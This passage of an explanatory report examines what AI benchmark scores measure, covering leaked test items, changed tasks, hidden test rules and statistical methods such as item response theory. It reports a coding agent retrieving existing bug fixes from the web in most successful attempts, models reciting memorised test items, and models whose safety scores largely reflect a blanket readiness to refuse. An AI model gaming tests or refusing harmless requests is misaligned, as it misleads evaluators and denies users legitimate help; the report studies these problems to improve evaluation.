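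Unlike these methods, freshly written replicas measure the effect on the score, at least roughly. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues created GSM1k, a new set of problems similar to those in GSM8K. If a model gets 90% on the old problems and 80% on the new ones, and people find both sets equally hard, then something about the old set is helping the model. It could be leaked answers, or practice on problems that resemble the old set more than the new one. If the two scores match, leaks probably aren't adding much, but practice could still be raising both.

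Changing a task so that the remembered answer is wrong can reveal more, provided that researchers examine the mistakes. If the boxes now hold 14 pencils and a model still answers 69, it has given the answer to the original question, and no obvious arithmetic mistake would produce that number. An answer of 82 is probably just a miscalculation.

### Models that recite the rest of the test

Qin and colleagues checked whether four public base models would recite complete items from 20 benchmarks. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, as testers often do with base models, but let it keep writing after it had answered. A base model typically then writes another question in the same format. The researchers checked whether that question was a real item from the same test set, ignoring anything already in the prompt.

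ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered one problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, and then wrote out the next four in order, including the official solutions and a typo, "examble". After one question from OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, it produced 15 more, of which 14 exactly matched items in the test set.

An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, all of its options or accompanying text, and the stored answer. The researchers ignored differences in capitalisation and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. A working program that differed from the official solution didn't count either. They then recomputed each model's ordinary scores with every leaked item marked wrong. The table shows the share of leaked items on five of the benchmarks, followed by the average scores on all 20.

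| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| Average score | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

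ERNIE fell from first place to last, while DeepSeek and Hy3 lost less than 2 points each. About a third of the points that DeepSeek and Hy3 lost are an artefact of one of the 20 benchmarks, WinoGrande. It consists of paired sentences that differ in a single word, so a model that sees one can often write the other. For this reason, 13% to 14% of its items were flagged as leaked for each of the four models. Qin and colleagues warn against treating these matches as evidence of leaks, but they still mark the items wrong.

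### What marking leaked items wrong does to a score

The evidence that ERNIE had trained on test items is about as good as such evidence gets. It's less clear what the recomputed scores show. If L is the share of items that leaked, a the accuracy on those items and b the accuracy on the rest, then

original score = La + (1 − L)b,

recomputed score = (1 − L)b.

However good the model is, its recomputed score can't exceed 1 − L, the share of items not found to have leaked. A perfect mathematician who had seen 80% of GSM8K would score at most 20%. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score fell from 100% to 3.66% even though it solved all six of the 164 problems that the researchers hadn't found leaked.

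The published figures are enough to work out a and b for ERNIE on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Original score | Leaked items marked wrong | Accuracy on leaked items | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100% | 3.7% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | 86% |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76% | 50% |

The correction took 84 points off ERNIE's OpenBookQA score, although the model did almost as well on items that had not leaked. GPQA-Main is the clearest case of an inflated score. ERNIE's accuracy there was 26 points higher on leaked items, and its 50% on the rest is about what the other three models got on the whole benchmark. If ERNIE had also got 50% on the leaked items, its overall score would have been about 9 points lower than the 59% it got, but the correction took off 26 points.

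That estimate assumes that the leaked items were as hard as the others. They may have been easier, because a popular question with a well-known answer is both easier to answer and more likely to appear widely online. The other three models recited no complete GPQA items, so comparing their accuracy on the leaked questions and on the rest would show whether the leaked ones were easier. The same doubt applies to a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, which *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites as evidence of contamination. On two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, Riddell, Ni and Cohan found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the items most and least similar to the training data.

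Marking leaked items wrong also moves ERNIE from first place to last among the four models, whereas excluding those items leaves it first. Its accuracy on the remaining items, averaged across benchmarks, is about 84%, roughly 4 points ahead of the next model. On the six benchmarks where the researchers found almost no leaks from ERNIE, it averages 85.4%, against 83.7% for Hy3. ERNIE's fall to last place is therefore no evidence that it is the least capable of the four.

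But the remaining items aren't necessarily new to the model. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval with stricter tests. ERNIE recited 98.8% of those questions, yet only 6.1% counted as leaked, because the model also had to recite the official HumanEval+ solution. A high score on the other 93.9% is little evidence of how the model does on unseen problems. Qin and colleagues say that finding no matches doesn't show that the training data were clean.

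The correction is useful as a deliberately harsh lower figure because it gives no credit for items the model could have recited. The model might have got some of those items right anyway, so the correction can overstate what a score "owes" to leaked examples, which is what Qin and colleagues say it measures. Harding and Sharadin's protocol would be less harsh, since it discards recited answers, which then count neither for the model nor against it.

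### When testers can take the answers away

Testers can block an agent from looking up answers and rerun the test, but they can't simply remove a memorised answer from a model. Jain did the former for Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, which tested agents on SWE-Bench Pro. The benchmark uses bugs that programmers have already fixed, so an agent with access to the public web or the project's later history may find the fix.

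Jain used an AI auditor to read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 without telling it which ones had passed. According to the auditor, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of the successful attempts. When Jain blocked access to the fixes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

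If Jain had marked the looked-up answers wrong, as Qin and colleagues did with leaked items, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32%, but it scored 73% when rerun without web access. Evidently it could solve most of the bugs whose fixes it had looked up, and looked them up because they were available. Models may likewise be able to solve most leaked items without having memorised them. The 14-point drop could overstate the effect of the lookups, because removing web access also removes legitimate help. But Opus may remember some of the fixes from training, in which case 73% is still too high.

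Whether a looked-up fix should count depends on which capability the benchmark targets, as Jain acknowledges. A programmer who finds and uses an existing fix for her bug has done her job well. Such a success exemplifies skill at finding existing solutions, which many employers would pay for, but it does not exemplify the ability to repair a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

### MaxxBench and the difficulty of changed tasks

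MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released in October 2026, tests whether coding agents can handle changes to familiar tasks. They took 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and changed the requirements or the starting code, for instance by requiring lowercase file names. They updated the tests and reference solutions to match, so a solution to the original task may fail.

Qin and colleagues ran two models on both versions with the same software, making four attempts at each original task and two at each changed one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. With only 89 tasks, chance could easily shift either drop by six or seven points, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but both drops are about twice that or more.

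Qin and colleagues think the models may have overfitted to the original tasks. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, DeepSWE's makers wrote those tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the public projects concerned. Leaked solutions are therefore not the most obvious explanation, although solutions could still have reached a model's training data after the benchmark came out.

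The changed tasks may also just be harder. An extra requirement gives an agent another way to fail, and altered starting code may be less tidy than the original. Qin and colleagues report no check on this. They say that many agents' scores dropped sharply on MaxxBench, but we would also expect that if the tasks were harder for everyone.

Testing a model that finished training before DeepSWE existed could separate the two explanations. If its score fell by the same 13 to 16 points, familiarity with the original tasks wouldn't be needed to explain the drop. Testing skilled programmers who hadn't seen either version could also work.

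It would also help to know how the agents failed. If their solutions still met the old requirement, they were either remembering the original task or following a general habit. A capital letter in the wrong place could come from either, because programmers often capitalise certain file names. A solution that met an arbitrary requirement found only in the original task would be much stronger evidence of recall. Without such details, the drops show that success on the original tasks overstates success on the changed ones, but not why.

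### Rules that the task never stated

Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks done through typed commands, provides evidence closer to that kind. Its hidden tests sometimes enforce rules that the task description doesn't mention. In a November 2026 report that Qin and colleagues describe, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such rules as though they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did.

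Qin and colleagues repeated the test with one attempt per task. K3.1 Pro stated at least one apparent hidden rule while solving 9 of 63 tasks, and K3 did so in 1. They also wrote the opening of each model's reasoning to prompt it to list the instructions it had received. K3.1 Pro then listed hidden rules in 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 in 6. An AI judge decided what counted as a hidden rule, so the numbers are approximate, and a model that has to list its instructions may make some up. But that should affect both models, and K3.1 Pro still listed hidden rules far more often.

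One task is to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. Its description doesn't specify vocal ranges, but K3.1 Pro listed exactly the four ranges that the hidden tests check. This is some evidence of memorisation, but weaker than it looks, because music textbooks give conventional ranges for soprano, alto, tenor and bass, and the test's author may have used the same ones. A task about radioactivity in food provides stronger evidence. The model considered an extra correction that seemed physically reasonable, then rejected it by citing an instruction that the task didn't contain.

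The best evidence of memorisation comes from Schaeffer and Räuker's edited tasks. When they changed a task file to contradict one of the hidden rules, K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule. A model that had guessed the rule from convention should have dropped it once the file contradicted it. A very strong habit could have the same effect, but it's hard to see why the newer model would have acquired so many habits that match one benchmark's tests.

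None of this shows how much K3.1 Pro's score depends on the hidden rules. If a test enforces a rule that the task should have stated, an agent that knows the rule may only avoid an unfair obstacle, and it still has to do the rest of the work. The agent may also have known the rule and failed anyway.

### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

On SWE-bench Verified, unfair tests and leaked answers made each other worse. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after experts had removed faulty problems from the original SWE-bench, and it became a standard measure of progress in AI coding. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months.

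OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task didn't specify, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered that bug and two others.

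OpenAI's audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 tasks were seriously flawed. The 59.4% share of audited tasks with such flaws isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited tasks that a model had trouble with. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score about 84%, only 3 points above the best score at the time. Further gains would therefore depend increasingly on guessing or knowing what the tests required.

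GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, apparently using information that the task descriptions didn't contain. One task required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A programmer who knew later versions of Django could have remembered the same thing without seeing the benchmark. Whether the information came from the benchmark or from Django makes little difference to the score, because in either case the model didn't get the requirement from the task.

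OpenAI looked for leaks more widely by having GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce an official fix or details of a task description in at least some cases. Some of the published examples are stronger evidence of a leak than others. GPT-5.2 produced the official fix after receiving most of a one-line description, which said that the program shouldn't query the database when there is no username. A good programmer might have written much the same code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, which is harder to explain without a leak. Gemini 3 Flash recited parts of both the description and the fix after receiving only a task's identifier.

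These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't say how many, so nobody can use them to work out how much the scores were inflated. OpenAI concludes that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software development. This is reasonable for small gains near the top, but the published evidence doesn't establish it for large ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* also notes a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. However, OpenAI did publish evidence against its own model.

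OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The same probe had found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model had recited a complete fix. But OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, mostly for the same reasons as before. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if the top model solved every sound task, it must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work, and others enforce requirements that the model had to guess, remember or look up.

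The labs knew about the risk before then. Ganhotra, who wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail, points to two product launches in which companies reported scores with footnotes about it. OpenAI wrote in its footnote for GPT-5.5 that labs had noted evidence of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro, and Anthropic wrote in its footnote for Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged some of the problems in three versions of SWE-bench.

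### Replacing the items

Benchmark makers can keep replacing leaked items with new ones, but having people write them is slow and expensive. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses AI models to write multiple-choice questions from textbooks on machine learning and finance. One model works out a chain of steps that leads to an answer, then writes a question that requires those steps. Another model checks the result. The researchers leave out the books' own exercises so that the questions don't copy problems that models may have seen.

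Experts who solved a random tenth of the questions found errors in 3% of the machine learning answers and none of the finance answers, compared with reported error rates of about 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU. They spent an average of 24 minutes on each problem, so careful checking still takes a lot of time even when questions are quick to write.

New questions prevent a model from reciting old answers, but they don't remove every advantage. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the questions, and Claude Opus 4.6, which checked them, were also among the models tested. It would be useful to know whether these two do better on these questions than on comparable ones written by people. The textbooks may also be in the training data, though that matters less if the target is knowledge of the subject. Islam and colleagues intend to make the method public, and any developer can then use it to produce practice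 questions in the benchmark's style.

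## Whether statistics can separate capability from format

Experiments that change an item show how much the change affects scores. Statistical methods instead compare existing scores from many models on many tests to see which scores rise and fall together. If the models that do best on arithmetic questions with answer options also do best without them, arithmetic probably matters more to the scores than the options do. This works well when the scores cover the same capability in several formats, but most collections of benchmark scores weren't designed that way.

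### Two capabilities in two formats

The standard design for separating capability from format comes from psychology. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treat every test as a "trait-method unit", whose scores depend on both the trait it targets and the method it uses. A single test can't separate the two, so Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

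One of their examples uses data from 1934 on schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty and other traits, measured by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy on the association test. The children probably had one overall impression of each classmate and rated every trait accordingly, but anyone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest. The association test was also unreliable, but that alone would have allowed a correlation of up to about 0.48 between the two measures of courtesy.

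An invented example shows how the method would work for benchmarks. Many models take four tests, which cover arithmetic and law, each with answer options and with open questions. Suppose that the differences between models on each test have four independent sources: 0.40 of the variance comes from a general strength that helps on every test, 0.15 from the specific capability, 0.30 from skill with the format, and 0.15 from everything else, including chance. A model's standardised score for capability c in format f is then

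score = √0.40 · G + √0.15 · C_c + √0.30 · F_f + √0.15 · E,

where G, C_c, F_f and E are independent and each have a variance of 1. The correlation between two tests is the sum of the shares they have in common. Arithmetic with options and arithmetic without them share the general part and the capability, so they correlate at 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55. Arithmetic and law with options share the general part and the format, so they correlate at 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70.

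| | Arithmetic, options | Arithmetic, open | Law, options | Law, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, options | 1 | | | |
| Arithmetic, open | 0.55 | 1 | | |
| Law, options | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1 | |
| Law, open | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 1 |

Campbell and Fiske want tests of the same trait to correlate well above zero, and more strongly than tests that share neither trait nor method. The 0.55 passes both checks. They also want it to exceed the correlation between different traits measured by the same method, and here it fails, because 0.55 is less than 0.70. To predict how a model will do on multiple-choice law questions, it would be better to look at its multiple-choice arithmetic than at its answers to open law questions. (Their remaining requirement, that the traits relate to each other in the same way under every method, tells us little with only two traits.)

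In this example, subtracting the table's 0.40 for tests that share neither capability nor format leaves 0.15 for the specific capability and 0.30 for the format. Format therefore accounts for twice as much of the variance as the specific capability. The tests still measure more than format, because general strength and the specific capability together account for 55% of the variance.

If every test had used answer options, the only correlation between arithmetic and law would have been 0.70, and nobody could have told how much of it came from the options. The four tests still have this problem on a smaller scale, because the effect of anything they all share, such as being in English or being marked by a program, is included in the 0.40 and looks like general strength.

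The example also shows how to compare a model's ability in arithmetic with its ability in law. If both tests use the same format, subtracting one score from the other cancels the general and format parts, and the specific capabilities account for half of the variance in the difference. If the formats differ, the specific capabilities account for only a quarter.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

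*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* applies this reasoning to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of which are about safety. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, such as reasoning or bias, and checked how similarly they ranked the models. For reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they also tested whether a shared concept or a shared format better predicted agreement between two benchmarks. Format predicted it better, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for concept. When they defined format only by whether a language model graded the benchmark, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer helped predict agreement.

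This resembles the invented example, but the evidence is weaker because nobody had built a test of every concept in every format. If most refusal benchmarks use a language model as the judge and most reasoning benchmarks don't, then grouping benchmarks by whether a model grades them partly groups them by whether they test refusal. SGBench-mcq, a multiple-choice refusal test, gives cleaner evidence, since it ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like open-ended refusal tests. Similarly, in bias tests, gender and race scores from one benchmark agreed more than gender scores from two different benchmarks.

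Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed with each other about as well as reasoning benchmarks agreed among themselves. Campbell and Fiske would count this against the claim that the two kinds of benchmark measure different things. But the researchers didn't remove the effect of general ability, which could hide a smaller real difference. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024, so they don't seem to depend on one generation of models.

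### Item response theory

Correlations between total scores ignore which items a model got right. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, works with the individual answers. In a common version, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a, its discrimination, says how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. For multiple-choice items, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* gives a version with a guessing probability c:

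P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

With four options, c is 0.25, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty of the item about Maya's pencils has a 62.5% chance of getting it right.

Software estimates each model's ability, θ, together with the item properties from a table of right and wrong answers. The table doesn't specify which capability is being measured, so θ stands for whatever best explains why some models succeed more than others. The guessing probability doesn't remove the effect of the format, because it is the same for every model. If some models are better than others at ruling out wrong options, that skill becomes part of θ.

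A version with several dimensions can give that skill its own place:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b))).

Suppose θ₁ is arithmetic and θ₂ is skill with answer options, and an item has a₁ = a₂ = 1 and b = 0. One model has θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 0, and another has θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 2. Both have an 88% chance of answering correctly. Removing the options sets a₂ to 0, which leaves the first model's chance at 88% but lowers the second's to 50%. The software can distinguish these models only if the data include both kinds of item, so, as with Goodman's riddle, more four-option problems of the same kind wouldn't help.

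### What safety benchmarks measure

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, audits benchmarks using item response theory with several dimensions. The researchers fitted it to the answers of 100 open-weight models on over 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten for safety. The method wasn't given these labels, but it found two main dimensions, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety. The table shows how scores on six of the safety benchmarks correlate with each dimension. The direction of an estimated dimension is arbitrary, so the minus signs in the safety column don't indicate a problem.

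| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| ToxiGen | 0.40 | −0.32 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | 0.21 |

Scores on BBQ, the test of social stereotypes, are associated almost entirely with reasoning. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it failed to detect that the text doesn't say who is strong. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* also found that BBQ accuracy agrees more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The paper adds that BBQ is often the only bias score in recent commercial releases, so a company could appear to have reduced its model's bias when it had mainly improved its reasoning.

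WMDP tests dangerous knowledge, for example of biology or hacking, and models score higher when they don't provide it. Models that reason better therefore score worse. The benchmark can still be useful for finding out what a model could teach an attacker, but a low score isn't evidence that a model is badly behaved.

Format could explain part of these two results. BBQ and WMDP are multiple-choice tests, while most of the other safety benchmarks let models respond freely to a request. The "general reasoning" dimension may therefore include some skill at choosing among listed answers. It can't consist only of that skill, because scores on MATH and IFEval (a test of following instructions) also correlate with it at about 0.7, and neither test lists answers to choose from. To settle the question, researchers would need to give the same models open-ended versions of BBQ and WMDP.

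BenchMIRT predicted with 79% accuracy whether a model's unseen answer would be right, compared with 70% for a simple method that uses only the model's average score on the benchmark. But the average was slightly better for ranking models on unseen items. Ai2 notes that all the models came out by March 2025, and that other benchmarks might produce other dimensions.

Even a benchmark that is clearly about safety may measure several things at once. HarmBench tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Borsboom requires that an attribute exist before a test can measure it. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) therefore asked, in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, whether a single tendency to refuse could explain how 81 AI models answered 398 HarmBench items. They fitted several statistical models to 80% of the answers and used them to predict the rest. The table converts their results into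 the probability that each statistical model typically assigned to the observed answer.

| Statistical model | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|
| One dimension | 62.5% |
| One dimension, with a minimum pass rate for each item | 72.5% |
| Two dimensions, chosen by the software | 75.1% |
| Three dimensions, by the form of the request | 77.3% |
| Seven dimensions, by the type of harm | 77.5% |

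A single tendency looks inadequate, though less so than the first row suggests. Allowing each item a minimum pass rate closes about two thirds of the gap, so much of the failure came from the shape of the curve rather than a missing dimension.

The extra dimensions are harder to interpret. The three-dimensional model separates direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. The seven-dimensional one divides the same items by subject, such as cybercrime or misinformation. The two predict almost equally well, so the results don't show whether AI models differ more in how they react to the form of a request or to its subject. Copyright is a separate category in both, and may account for much of the improvement. Ai2 likewise found that HarmBench's copyright items, such as requests for song lyrics, had much less to do with safety than the rest.

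### What leaderboard scores have in common

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed a much larger set of models, with more than 4,000 entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested open models on six benchmarks. They began with factor analysis, which explains the correlations between many results by a few unobserved variables called factors. They compared six arrangements of factors and preferred one with a general factor that affects every item and a separate factor for each benchmark. A model's score on the general factor rises strongly with its size.

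Even in the best arrangement, the benchmark factors couldn't fully explain how closely results on some pairs of items were related. Some of the more flexible arrangements also fitted well when the researchers assigned items to benchmarks at random, which suggests that a good fit is weak evidence that the benchmarks measure distinct capabilities.

Hardy and colleagues also used generalizability theory, which divides the variance in scores among its possible sources. The largest share, 43%, came from the benchmark, mostly because some benchmarks are harder than others. Another 8.6% came from the contributor who submitted the model, 4.2% from the model's architecture, and 1.9% from how its developers had tuned it for use. Combinations of these factors and unexplained variance made up the rest. The benchmark's share doesn't help compare models that took the same tests, and excluding it raises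 the contributor's share to about 15%.

These percentages don't measure how much format matters, because the six benchmarks differ in both format and subject, and the analysis didn't treat format as a separate source of variance. "Contributor" also covers many things, including training data and methods, so some of the variance attributed to it surely reflects real differences in capability.

Models that use a chat template, a fixed layout for conversations, scored much higher on the factor specific to IFEval, which tests instruction following, but lower on the factor specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. Model size made almost no difference to the IFEval factor. Following instructions about how to answer therefore seems to depend more on tuning than on general ability. A developer could improve it, and gain points on any benchmark with a strict answer format, without making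 the model better at the subject. The leaderboard data can't prove that tuning was the cause, because the models also differed in other ways.

When the researchers ranked models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average, the order stayed broadly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.86. About 90% of models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

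### The structured capabilities model

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues instead that the general factor mostly reflects model size. The thesis analyzes the scores of 4,395 models from the same leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BBH, a collection of difficult language and logic puzzles. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared, and larger models tended to score higher on it.

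The structured capabilities model instead includes size from the start. For a model j with nⱼ parameters (the numbers it learns in training),

capabilityⱼ = w · log nⱼ + εⱼ,

where w is how much size helps and εⱼ allows models of the same size to differ. The capabilities, plus measurement error, then determine the scores. With several capabilities, each has its own w. The shared variance was now spread more evenly, with 41%, 36% and 14% for the three largest factors. One goes with simple tasks such as counting objects, another with tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third with keeping track of things over several steps.

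These descriptions are plausible, but a theme is easy to find once you know which tasks go together. A better test is whether the capabilities predict scores that were not used to estimate them. The thesis left out one subtask at a time and estimated the capabilities from the other 18. It then used the lower-scoring 80% of models to learn how the missing subtask depended on those capabilities, and predicted the top 20%'s scores on it.

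On 12 of the 19 subtasks, the new method had a smaller error than an existing method based on scaling laws, which predict performance from model size or computing power. Its average error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the existing method and 3.561 for a prediction from size alone. However, the advantage over the existing method was not statistically significant. A fair coin would land heads in at least 12 of 19 tosses about 18% of the time. Around 70% of the difference in average error between the two methods also came from a single subtask.

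The unseen subtasks were also fairly similar to the others. All 19 subtasks were multiple choice, and the testers took the letter the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Skill at choosing letters could therefore be part of every estimated capability and would still help predict an unseen subtask.

The general factor could still be a capability even if it is linked to model size. Larger models may be better at most things, and removing the effect of size would then remove much of what people want to measure. In both analyses, general performance rises with size, but neither can show how much of that performance depends on answer options.

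### Questions worded in opposite directions

Personality questionnaires are a much clearer case, because many contain pairs of items that separate the trait from the way someone responds. A worried person agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool". Someone who tends to agree with everything agrees with both.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. On a scale from 1 to 5, let F be the average answer to items worded towards a trait, R the average answer to items worded against it, θ the trait and b the response bias. Apart from random error,

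F = θ + b and R = 6 − θ + b.

Half the difference between F and R therefore gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

θ = 3 + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − 3.

A worried person who answers 4 and 2 has a trait score of 4 and no bias, while a model that answers 4 to both items has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. If the questionnaire had contained only "I worry about things", the person and the model would have looked equally anxious.

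F should fall as R rises if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and rise with R if they differ mainly in bias. Among people, the correlation between F and R ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 across the five personality traits. Among models, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.81. The share of the variance due to bias is (1 + r)/2, where r is this correlation, which gives 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models. Leaving out the five models that gave the same number for every item didn't change the pattern.

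Psychologists often check whether answers to different items in a questionnaire correlate, since this suggests that the items measure the same thing. That check would have missed the problem here. The models' answers were very consistent on questionnaires and behavioural tasks where nearly all the items were scored in the same direction, but consistency fell to about zero on balanced ones. On average, proprietary models had about half as much bias as open ones, though still more than the average person.

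Meyer and colleagues don't conclude that models have no stable dispositions. Items such as "I like to go to parties" may not suit a language model. We also shouldn't apply the 81% to 90% figure to benchmarks with right and wrong answers, because a model can't get a high score on those just by agreeing.

However, the same idea works for refusals. A model that refuses everything gets full marks on harmful requests and none on harmless ones, so the two kinds of request act like items worded in opposite directions. If models differed mainly in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, those that did better on one kind should also do better on the other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found a strong negative relationship between the two scores. Models therefore seem to differ largely in how readily they refuse, and a high score on harmful requests alone is poor evidence of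 good judgement.

### Related models

Most of these analyses treat each model as an independent observation, but Hardy and colleagues note that many leaderboard entries are further-trained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. These versions may share a weakness because they inherited it, and this can appear in the statistics as a link between two capabilities.

Suppose that 100 models consist of ten families of ten, and that scores within a family correlate at 0.8. For estimating an average, they are worth about as much as

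100 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 12

unrelated models. Meyer and colleagues' 56 models and Ai2's 100 may therefore contain much less independent information than their numbers suggest. Hardy and colleagues partly correct for this by modelling differences between contributors, but contributors may also start from the same base model.

Even without this problem, benchmarks typically have many more items than models, whereas an ordinary exam has more test-takers than questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions based on six popular benchmarks. They found that the methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Adding items to a benchmark is easy, but it doesn't increase the number of unrelated models.

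### Rating what items demand

Another approach, the ADeLe project, starts with the items instead of the scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) uses rubrics to rate what each item demands and builds profiles of models' capabilities from the ratings. A rater might give the problem about Maya's pencils low ratings for arithmetic and reading, and zero for specialist knowledge. If a model does well on items up to a certain arithmetic rating and begins to fail above it, that rating is a rough measure of the model's arithmetic ability.

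Rating the items avoids having to name a factor afterwards, because the raters decide what each scale means before they see any results. The ratings also don't depend on which models are in the sample. Raters could rate working with answer options as a separate demand. But they can rate only the features they think of, and Buckner's image classifiers relied on features that people couldn't see.

Ratings don't help much if the demands always rise together. When the problems with the hardest arithmetic also have the longest stories, a model could be failing them because of either. Separating the two then requires new items, such as a page-long story that only requires adding 7 and 5, and a bare request to multiply 4,817 by 629.

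## What an evaluation report should say a score shows

Changing test items and using statistics can rule out some explanations of a high score, but most readers see only a sentence such as "Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 83.8% on 89 coding tasks." Whoever writes that sentence has to decide how much to claim, from the model's performance on those 89 tasks on the day of the test to its ability to do a programmer's work.

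### A ladder of claims

Each claim in the table goes further than the one above it and usually needs more evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| These items | The model succeeded on these items under these conditions | The benchmark version, settings and number of attempts, and a check on the marking |
| New items | It would do about as well on new items of the same form | How the makers chose the items, the sampling error, and a check for leaks |
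| New forms | It would still succeed with another answer format or wording | Results on variants, with evidence that they are no harder |
| Real use | It has a capability that people can rely on outside the benchmark | A definition of the capability, and either results from that kind of work or evidence that the benchmark predicts them |

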